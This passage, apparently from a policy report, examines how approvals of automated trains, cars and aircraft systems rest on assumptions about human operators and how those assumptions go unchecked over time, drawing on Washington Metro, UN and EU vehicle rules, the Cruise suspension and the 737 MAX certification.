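The commission had called for thorough training of operators and controllers before the return, and Metro created a course on the automatic mode. But in 2022, nearly half of Metro's 500 operators had overdue recertifications, and METRO Magazine's *Lapse in WMATA Operator Certification to Impact Some Service* (2022) reported that Metro was removing 72 of them from service. An audit by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2022) found that Metro had no documented criteria for judging whether trainees were proficient in safety-critical tasks.

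In February 2024, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2024) said in an order that Metro was listing operators as certified even though their records showed that they had not attempted or passed required tests. Metro had not finished correcting this when the commission approved automatic trains on the Red Line ten months later. In August 2025, when automatic trains were running on every line, the commission's *Audit of Metrorail’s Control Center and Rail Operations* (2025) still listed both corrective plans from the order as open and due in 2026. The audit also found that Metro gave operators no refresher training on incidents and emergencies.

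The commission seems to have treated the machine's certification and the operators' certification as separate. That is defensible, since an operator with an overdue test is a problem whether the automation or the operator is driving, and might be a smaller one when the automation is. But safety depends on the operators when the automation fails, and the commission had just found that Metro could not show from its records that all of them were qualified.

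### Overruns after the restart

Automatic trains began to run past their stopping points soon after the restart. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) records 133 overruns on the Red Line by 28 January, about three a day, of which 119 were in automatic mode. In 2023, when operators drove by hand, Metro reported 144 across the whole system, or one every two or three days, although the two counts may not use the same threshold.

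Metro identified two operator buttons as potential causes. One stops automatic driving, and the other cancels a programmed station stop. Metro told operators not to use the cancel button, and to press the stop button only if the train lost the station-stop signal or was still going faster than 20 mph at a marker near the end of its approach. In February, inspectors made an unannounced visit to a training class and found instructors teaching the new rules.

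The overruns continued, and in April 2025, after 217 of them since December, the commission refused to let Metro extend automatic operation to other lines. About 38% were by three or more cars, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* (2025). The commission approved an expansion the following month, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025), and the remaining lines followed on 15 June. An inspection by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2025) found that every operator its staff met on the newly automated lines had completed the required training. Even so, Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025) reported in June that Metro had not settled on a cause for the overruns, though the expansion had brought few incidents.

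Before the restart, the main evidence about operators and the automatic mode was that the operators had taken a course. Within weeks, the commission learned much more from the overrun counts about how the operators and the equipment worked together. It used the counts to hold back the other lines but did not withdraw the Red Line's approval.

Metro wants to run the Red Line without operators. FOX 5 DC's *WMATA to vote on budget plan that includes Red Line automation* (2026) reported that officials gave operators' inconsistent acceleration and braking as one reason. It also reported that Metro would need platform doors and a new safety certification before passengers could ride the automated trains. Officials have since advanced the plan, which would take years to carry out, according to KSL's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*.

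## How long does an automated road vehicle's approval last, and what ends it?

The approval of an automated road vehicle usually has no end date of its own. In the European Union, it depends on a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system, and that certificate lasts at most three years. In the United States, no federal authority approves a vehicle before sale, and it is mainly the states that grant the permission a company can lose.

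### The UN rules of June 2026

WP.29 is the United Nations forum in Geneva where governments agree on common vehicle rules. In June 2026 it adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do all the driving within a defined set of conditions, called the operational design domain. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the two sets are identical, and the forum voted twice because they fall under separate treaties.

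UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty. Most of the treaty's members approve vehicle types before sale and accept one another's approvals. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *U.N. Plans to Set Safety Regulation Standards on Automated Driving* (2026) counts about 60 countries in this arrangement, including Japan, Britain and Germany. The companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, comes under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States and China. It has no force in a country until that country writes it into domestic law. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory should start that process, but it may report that it cannot adopt the rules and say why.

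Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would take effect roughly a month after the vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

### What the manufacturer has to show

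According to minutes reproduced in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and in-service monitoring (collecting and reporting safety data after sale) than on strict test methods with pass marks.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft global regulation. Under the draft, the manufacturer describes the system's operational design domain and argues, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, that the system is free from unreasonable risk within it. The authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests. The performance requirements are qualitative, for example that the system's driving must not cause a collision. The system must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful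 human driver.

The EU's own rules keep more of the traditional driving test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and automated valet parking. It lists a minimum set of tests that the authority must conduct or witness. For instance, the vehicle has to hold its lane for at least five minutes and avoid a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. Testers also simulate faults in individual units to see how the system reacts. Manufacturers can use simulation too, but it can't replace the physical tests.

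No such list can cover everything a vehicle will meet. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU regulation never resolves the uncertainty at approval and keeps adjusting both the rules and the technology after vehicles are on sale, making the public subjects in a continuing experiment. This seems accurate. Aviation does something similar with new engines on long routes, but those engines must meet a numerical limit, and the UN rules don't set one for automated driving. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, takes a milder view in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It welcomes the rules but calls them the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

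### The audit behind the approval

The UN rules require the manufacturer's safety management system to cover development, production and the years after sale, with periodic internal and external audits. Under the EU regulation, such an audit can limit how long an approval lasts.

Before the EU approves a vehicle type, the manufacturer must hold a certificate of compliance for its safety management system. The authority grants the certificate after an audit, for up to three years. The manufacturer arranges its own independent internal audits, for example every two years, and tells the authority about any change that affects the certificate. The authority can check compliance at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the manufacturer doesn't fix immediately. A successful new audit extends the certificate by another three years.

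If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the regulation treats this as a modification of the vehicle's approval, which can include withdrawing the approval. So a vehicle type could lose its approval even if no vehicle has shown a fault. European railway companies also hold periodic certificates, but a train's authorisation doesn't depend on them in this way.

Mutual recognition complicates the withdrawal of approvals under the UN system. During the drafting of Regulation 185, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that accept another country's approval. Britain replied that it applied only to the authority that had granted the approval, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. A country that finds dangerous vehicles on its roads can still alert the granting authority, and the 1958 treaty allows that country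 to prohibit their sale and use until the manufacturer has corrected the problem.

### Reports from the road

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the UN draft. Manufacturers notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical events, and report periodically on broader trends.

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must notify the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the European Commission of any critical occurrence without delay. A critical occurrence is a collision, with the system engaged, in which somebody needs medical attention, damage exceeds a threshold or an airbag deploys. The manufacturer has one month to report other serious events, such as the system driving outside its operational design domain or failing to bring the vehicle to a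 safe stop when it should have.

Every year the manufacturer must also report to the authority that granted the approval, normally giving rates per hour or per kilometre. The report must show that safety performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before the vehicles went on sale. Few aviation or rail rules require such a direct check for drift in an approved machine.

However, serious crashes are rare, which makes a slow decline in safety hard to see. Suppose a fleet normally has ten critical occurrences a year. If one year has 15, the system may have become 50% more dangerous, but chance alone would produce 15 or more about one year in twelve. If the manufacturer also counts near misses, and these are a hundred times as common, the same 50% rise, from 1,000 to 1,500, would be too large to attribute to chance.

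It is hard to define a near miss that predicts crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a European Commission test of two measures on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The measures were the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision if nobody changed speed. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation, they scored 0.883 and 0.832 respectively at telling crashes from normal driving. These are good scores, but the recordings came from human drivers, and an automated system may get into trouble in other ways.

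### What the reports contain about people

Under the EU regulation, a remote operator may restart the system, tell the vehicle to stop or confirm a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes while stationary, but may not drive it. Vehicles with a manual mode can switch modes only when stationary. Nobody therefore has to take over at speed, which removes much of the problem of lost driving practice.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to analyse remote operators' mistakes, but user errors and interactions between the vehicle and a remote operator during major failures appear only in the yearly report. If control room staff gradually became slower or more careless, the authority might learn of it from a yearly average, or not at all. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) widened the manufacturer's duty to make safety arrangements with other organisations,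 so that it covers service providers involved in deploying the vehicles. These may include the companies that staff control rooms, although the wording sets no test for the staff themselves.

Regulation 185 also covers vehicles that hand control back to a driver. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed stricter conditions for the handover. The driver would have to be able to reach the controls and have responded appropriately to the request to take over. If the driver wasn't ready in time, the vehicle would stop itself safely. The vehicle would check the actual driver at each handover, so the approval would depend less on an assumption about how quickly drivers in general take over, which the next section covers.

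For driver assistance, where the driver supervises throughout, the UN rules published on EUR-Lex explicitly warn that the better the system is, the more a driver is likely to trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise it over time.

### How authorities approve software updates

Makers of automated cars can change a vehicle's behaviour remotely and often, so the system stays the same only between updates. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that updates alter behaviour over time in ways that periodic certification cannot track.

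UN Regulation No. 156 addresses this by having an authority audit the manufacturer's software update management system and certify it, again for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer works out whether it affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. If it does, the authority has to extend the approval before the update is released; otherwise, the manufacturer can release it without asking. An identification number links the approved software to the approval, and the manufacturer has to change the number when an update alters the relevant functions. The certificate can also become out of date when the rules change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes an amendment that makes each certificate state which series of the rules it applies to.

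The manufacturer therefore makes the first judgement about whether a change matters, much as a European railway company does. This is easier with conventional code, because an engineer can often trace which functions a change affects. Retraining a learned model can shift its behaviour slightly in thousands of situations at once, and many small updates could together make a vehicle very different from the one the authority tested. Aviation has its changed product rule because small changes to aircraft can add up in the same way. The UN working group has left the thresholds for system updates to later work, according to a list on GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

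Members disagree about how much to require. The Netherlands has proposed regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through an audited management system covering data, development and monitoring, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. Japan has raised concerns that when a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, investigators may struggle to reproduce a decision or find the cause of an accident.

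The Dutch approach may be the only practical one if manufacturers release updates every month, but it relies heavily on in-service monitoring. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says monitoring should give early warning when a vehicle's responses deviate from those expected of the system that passed the assessment. With monthly updates, monitoring would gather only a month of evidence on each version before the next one replaced it.

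An update can also change the driver's job, for example by altering when the car asks for help. Regulation 156 requires that owners be able to get information about what an update changes. A pilot might need extra training after a comparable change to an aircraft, while car owners get a message on a screen.

### Why the roadworthiness inspection says little

Most European countries require periodic inspections of individual cars. The EU minimum is a first inspection four years after registration and one every two years after that. In Britain the first is usually due after three years and the rest are annual. Inspectors check brakes, tyres, steering, lights and emissions. For electronic systems they mostly look for warning lamps, and sometimes they also read stored fault codes.

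An inspection garage can't stage a cyclist swerving out from behind a van at dusk, and there would be little point in trying, since one good test of a software version is more useful than thousands of brief ones. Garages could usefully check for problems that vary from car to car, such as a slightly misaligned camera after a windscreen replacement, a worn sensor or a missed update.

The EU's rules for automated vehicles require the manufacturer's documents to describe how an inspector can check the system's operational status, functionality and software integrity. In April 2025 the Commission also proposed adding tests of electronic safety systems to the general inspection rules. Even an inspection that covered all of this would examine only the vehicle. Licensing rules, which a later section covers, govern the driver's skill.

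### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the British government authorise a vehicle for automated use if it can drive itself safely and legally. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives and must keep meeting the conditions of the authorisation. Companies that operate vehicles with nobody on board who could take over will need a separate licence.

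The government can order a company to comply, require it to make amends to people it has harmed, or fine it, all without ending the authorisation. It can also vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, and requires the government to monitor the overall performance of authorised vehicles and publish regular reports. Since those reports must compare performance with the act's safety principles, a decline across the whole fleet should become public.

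The British system cannot work fully until ministers make detailed regulations. In June 2025, a year after Parliament passed the act, the government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to implement the full act in the second half of 2027. Until then, the system is well designed, but there is no record of how its regulators use their powers.

### Self-certification and state permits in the United States

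American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards. Since the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicle types, there is no federal approval to expire. NHTSA investigates defects and requires recalls after certification. The standards don't explicitly address fully driverless systems, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*.

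NHTSA's standing order requires the companies served with it to report certain crashes within five calendar days of learning about them, if the automation was engaged at the time or in the 30 seconds before. Consumer Reports supports the order but wants companies to report the miles driven with the system engaged, since a count of crashes means little without them. It also wants companies to state in their reports whether they used remote assistance, which would make the human part of the system more visible.

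The UN rules will not change US law by themselves, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy them into its regulations. Consumer Reports warns that if the US borrowed only the safety case, without independent assessment, manufacturers could simply vouch for themselves. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

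States decide who may operate automated vehicles on their roads. California has one of the most developed systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

### How Cruise lost its permits

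In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, and then stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and started to pull over out of traffic, dragging the woman underneath the car for about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

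On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise initially showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. The commission suspended Cruise's permit for driverless passenger service the same day.

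Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board, so the authority's response was to put a person back at the controls, as in Washington after the 2009 train collision. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after such a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

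The case doesn't involve drift in any obvious way. After a collision, the car did what its designers intended, but in a situation they had not foreseen. A European authority would probably have called the accident a critical occurrence and required notification without delay. The DMV could act within weeks on what it had learned, without first showing that the car breached a federal standard. The DMV's complaint about disclosure mattered as much as the crash. The criminal penalties in the British act look sensible, because an authority that relies on evidence from vehicles in service depends on the company to supply it.

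### When the maker stops supporting the vehicle

When a car stops receiving updates, its software stays the same while roads, traffic rules and security threats go on changing. The average car in the EU is more than twelve years old, so many vehicles could spend years without updates.

EU approvals mainly govern the sale and registration of new vehicles. When production of a type ends, its approval no longer allows further sales, but the cars already on the road stay legal. Under the regulation on automated driving, the approval authority must keep the formal documents for at least ten years after production ends, and the manufacturer must keep its confidential safety analysis for ten years as well. The manufacturer's safety management certificate would also expire within three years, which would allow the authority to reconsider the approval.

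The authority would then need somebody to deal with. The regulation defines the lifetime of an automated driving system as the period in which it is available on the vehicle, so a manufacturer could perhaps end its support cleanly by switching the feature off. A bankrupt company might not be able to do even that. When the electric car maker Fisker collapsed in 2024, owners of its cars, which were not self-driving, had to organise to keep the cars' software and servers working.

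UN negotiators have known about the problem since at least 2019. Minutes from that year on GlobalAutoRegs show that the German and Dutch experts wanted the draft regulation under discussion to cover the "post-production" phase, the part of a product's life after manufacture has ended. UN Regulation No. 155, on cyber security, does require manufacturers to manage threats in this phase, but it presupposes that the manufacturer still exists.

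According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain proposed in October 2026 that the UN working group consider what an automated system should do when the remote support it expects is unavailable. The obvious answer for a driverless taxi is to stop safely, but a privately owned car with a steering wheel could still be driven manually. Its owner might have driven very little for years, and none of these rules would require a new driving test.

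## What does certification assume about the operator, and what happens when it is wrong?

Aircraft manufacturers usually make assumptions about operators during certification, when they rate the seriousness of each possible failure. If a trained crew is assumed to notice a failure and deal with it, the manufacturer can rate it as less serious, and the authority will then allow it to happen more often. Boeing rated one 737 MAX failure this way. The pilots who encountered it in service did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and 346 people died in two crashes.

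### How the FAA grades a failure

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the agency's current guidance on failures in airliner systems. It groups failures into five classes by severity, and the more severe the class, the rarer the failure has to be.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About once in 1,000 flight hours |
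| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About once in 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About once in 10 million hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About once in a billion hours |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. It assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion hours for each. The FAA uses the figures to help judge a design, not as targets for the accident rate.

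The severity class of a failure determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check complex software, as well as how often the failure is permitted to occur. In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is. The choice between "major" and "catastrophic" can therefore decide whether a system may depend on one sensor.

### How the expected response lowers the class

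The FAA counts the crew's ability to recognise a failure and act on it as an "alleviating factor", but it warns manufacturers not to substitute crew action for proper design. A manufacturer that relies on the crew should verify that the system gives a warning, that crews will recognise it, and that they can realistically take the required action in time. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength.

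The manufacturer doesn't have to estimate how often crews would succeed, because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If crews can recognise the indications and the action doesn't overload them, the analysis may assume they take the action. In the first section's formula for the accident rate, λ(1 − r), this sets r, the operator's chance of recovering, to 1.

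Suppose a failure happens once in 100,000 hours and would destroy the aircraft if the crew did nothing. If the analysis assumes the crew will always recover, the only effect is some extra work, so the failure is "major" and its frequency is just acceptable. But if crews recover 99 times in 100, the aircraft is lost once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures. To stay within that limit, crews would have to recover 9,999 times in 10,000.

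The FAA understandably doesn't ask for such a figure, since a manufacturer would need about 30,000 simulator trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that crews recover that often. But without the figure, airlines, like railways, have no approved success rate to compare their operators' results with.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is a version of the 737 with larger engines. Boeing found that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

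MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave a reading above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing designed the system for medium speeds and later extended it to low speeds. After a revision in March 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing kept its earlier hazard classification.

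### The four assumptions and the "major" rating

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight, even one that moved the stabiliser as far as the system could, as "major". The NTSB lists four of the assumptions it used:

- Crews would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could override it with the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering the failure would not take exceptional skill or strength.
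- The pilot would act immediately to reduce any extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised for such a failure.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models. The assumptions were also consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and the FAA's guide to flight testing contained the third assumption almost word for word.

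Boeing concluded from them that a crew would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the control column getting heavier. The crew could then return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim. If the stabilizer kept moving, they would recognise a "runaway stabilizer" and follow the existing procedure, switching off the electric trim with two cutout switches and trimming by hand.

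### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would. The pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop.

The simulator tests did not include the faults that might trigger MCAS. On a 737 MAX, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagree. These warnings did not appear in the simulator or in the parts of the safety analysis that the NTSB reviewed.

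Boeing had evidence that pilots could handle an unexplained trim movement when no other alerts were active. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. This looks like a fairly ordinary testing mistake. The engineers studied the trim movement in isolation, which left out the other alerts that made it hard to handle.

### How three crews responded

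The Lion Air aircraft that crashed had the same fault on its previous flight. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The crew countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched the trim off with the cutout switches, switched it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned almost at once. The crew worked through three checklists, trimmed by hand and landed. The captain told an engineer about the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light.

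On 29 October 2018 a different crew took off from Jakarta on Lion Air flight 610. They asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude and speed. MCAS activated when they retracted the flaps, and they countered it with electric trim. They extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few. All 189 people on board died.

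The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive nine days later. It described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and instructed crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight.

Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, its left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than its right. The captain partly countered the first nose-down movement and fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the directive instructed. They then had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the switches were on again. MCAS activated five seconds after those inputs, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

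One of the three crews recovered, although the analysis had treated recovery as certain. Three flights are too few to estimate r, and investigators examined them closely only because two ended in crashes. But they are strong evidence against the assumption that crews respond immediately. Even the crew that recovered did not start with the runaway stabiliser procedure, and the Ethiopian crew flew after the FAA had published instructions for this fault.

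### Was the assumption ever true?

An assumption about pilots can be false when the authority accepts it, or it can be true then and become false as pilots change, which is drift. The evidence shows that the 737 MAX was certified on an assumption that was wrong from the start. The model entered service in 2017 and the first crash came in 2018, hardly long enough for the world's pilots to change much.

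The response times in the FAA's guidance were also weakly supported. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, an industry body, summarises an international review of the aircraft's certification. The guidance has test pilots wait at least one second, to represent the time needed to recognise a failure, and then another one to three seconds before they react. Manufacturers appear to have turned this into a design assumption that an airline pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. But a test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it. The review found no studies behind the FAA's figures, and it cited a NASA experiment in which working airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event.

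Better evidence had been available for decades. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a literature review for the FAA, describes simulator studies from the early 1980s in which pilots needed two to three seconds to detect an alert that called for immediate action, five to six to decide what to do, and one to two to begin. The researchers concluded that designers should allow eight to eleven seconds. These studies used one type of aircraft, and responses can be faster. In a later experiment, pilots who had 40 seconds' notice of a possible collision reacted to the final instruction in under two seconds. Responses can also be much slower. When an autopilot unexpectedly levelled off during a descent, only seven of 16 pilots worked out what was happening, and those seven took 18 seconds on average.

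Congress evidently thought that changes in pilots might also have contributed, since it later ordered a review that would cover recent changes in US pilot standards and differences in training worldwide. The NTSB said its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, so the report doesn't settle whether crews with more manual practice would have coped. To show drift, someone would have to run the same realistic test at approval and again years later. Boeing's test had left out the alerts, so it did not provide a sound baseline.

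Better tests before approval can reveal assumptions about operators that are wrong from the start, but they cannot detect drift that happens after approval. Most of the reforms since 2019 concern the work done before approval.

### Grounding and redesign

After the second crash, authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. The FAA prohibited flights but did not suspend the type certificate, although it had suspended the DC-10's. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once for each high reading and to let pilots hold the nose up with the control column alone. The FAA also called for simulator training. The redesign reduced false activations and made each one easier to survive, so the approval now depends less on how the crew responds.

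### The NTSB's recommendations and the new law

In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX wherever the company had assumed that pilots would act immediately and correctly, taking into account every alert that could appear, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed (A-19-10). It asked for the same reassessment of all other US-certified airliners (A-19-11) and asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about this (A-19-12). It also called for sound methods of testing assumptions about pilots' responses (A-19-13) and for rules and guidance that use those methods (A-19-14). Finally, it asked for design standards for displays that would help crews work out which problem to deal with first (A-19-15) and for a requirement to install them (A-19-16).

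Section 44743 of the U.S. Code, *Pilot training requirements*, which Congress passed in December 2020, bars the FAA from issuing a new or amended type certificate for an airliner with 30 or more seats unless the applicant has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. Test data, analysis or another technical method must support the assumptions, and they must reflect the scientific consensus among human factors experts.

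This prohibition takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues certain regulations, which are to follow an expert review of the assumptions that the FAA and manufacturers use. Congress let the FAA decide which of the review's recommendations need regulations, so the prohibition, though it sounds strict, has no fixed starting date.

A separate section of the Code requires new airliner types to have an alerting system that helps the crew decide what to do first. The section exempts applications made before the law passed, but a later amendment covers the 737 MAX. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), every 737 MAX in service must have an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings. The deadline is three years after the FAA approves the 737-10, the largest model,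 which it had not done as of December 2025. The changes address the distractions that Boeing had left out of its tests.

### What the FAA has issued

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is the largest change to the rules on failures since the accidents. It mainly concerns hidden faults that become dangerous when a second fault occurs. Its list of the NTSB recommendations it addresses includes none of the seven from 2019. It cites the FAA's general power to make safety rules rather than the 2020 act, so it does not seem to have started the time period for the prohibition.

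The guidance issued with the rule is more relevant. It tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew does not respond as expected, and to have specialists, including human factors specialists, review the assumed actions. Another FAA notice lists information that manufacturers must disclose, including the workings of any system that, like MCAS, can change the flight path without a crew command.

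The methods the NTSB asked for in A-19-13 are harder to produce. Cardosi and colleagues found no valid way to reliably predict how pilots will behave in actual operations. Congress has required manufacturers to use airline pilots of varying experience in operational evaluations, which should help. But the FAA's tests of training needs usually involve only two or three crews besides its own pilots. If one crew in ten would fail a test, three crews would all pass it 73% of the time.

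Industry has tried to fill part of the gap. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a voluntary method in which specialists list the mistakes a crew could make, judge how bad each would be and look for ways to limit the damage. The method does not measure how often crews make these mistakes.

### Does anyone have to check the assumption again?

Nothing described here requires anyone to check periodically whether an approved assumption about pilots is still true. The closest NTSB recommendation, A-19-11, would reopen the assessments of existing aircraft, but only once.

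A committee of experts that reviewed the FAA's certification process in 2020 recommended that manufacturers give airlines a summary of the assumptions in their safety assessments, and that airlines be required to monitor early signs of whether those assumptions hold in service. The FAA's *Response to Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) describes planned guidance under which manufacturers would monitor their own assumptions, in coordination with airlines' safety management systems and under FAA oversight. This would have been a check for drift. The FAA has since taken a step towards it with a 2024 rule that gives manufacturers until 2027 to set up their own safety management systems, which must look for changes in the operating environment that create new hazards. A decline in pilots' skills could count as such a change, but the rule sets no threshold for pilots' responses that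 would prompt a new assessment.

The expert review that Congress ordered was to examine how the FAA and manufacturers adjust safety assessments, procedures, training and design when their assumptions change, according to GAMA's copy of the act. This provision requires a review of that process but does not by itself require anyone to reassess an aircraft.

The 2024 guidance mentions in-service data mainly as a way to relax requirements. For example, a manufacturer that lacks good data at approval can make its analysis more cautious and later use in-service experience to lengthen the interval between checks. When somebody modifies an aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety assessment, and the result may be a simple statement that the old assessment still applies. An assumption about the pilots of 2025 could therefore carry over into an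 aircraft built in 2045.

Cardosi and colleagues suggest that the FAA explore collecting anonymous data on pilots' performance after approval. FAA staff they interviewed also thought such data would be useful. A large database of flight data and pilots' safety reports already exists, but the cost of preparing it and the confidentiality agreements that protect it could make it hard to use.

### Ten seconds to take back a car

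UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's attention. When such a car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it asks the driver to take over and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The regulation originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h. Members later raised the limit to 130 km/h but kept the ten-second minimum, in which a car at the new limit travels about 360 metres.

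The regulation doesn't explain the figure, and research only partly supports it. Bo Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to take over, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Many of the experiments put drivers in urgent situations, which makes them hurry. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at 70 mph with no emergency, and the drivers took between about two seconds and almost 26 seconds.

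Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steady their steering. Ten seconds is therefore probably enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but too short for many to return to normal driving.

The regulation handles slow drivers better than the 737 MAX's approval handled slow pilots, because the car can act safely by itself if nobody responds. The car also checks that drivers are awake and, when they take the wheel after a request, that they are paying attention. The regulation has no comparable protection against a driver who takes over promptly and looks at the road but then steers or brakes badly.

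Drift could matter here because the people in these experiments had mostly learned to drive by hand and still did so regularly. A driver who has let the car handle motorways for ten years may grasp the wheel just as quickly but take far longer to regain control. Manufacturers must monitor safety incidents involving the system, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to measure takeovers again as drivers change.

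## How often must pilots, train drivers and car drivers be re-tested?

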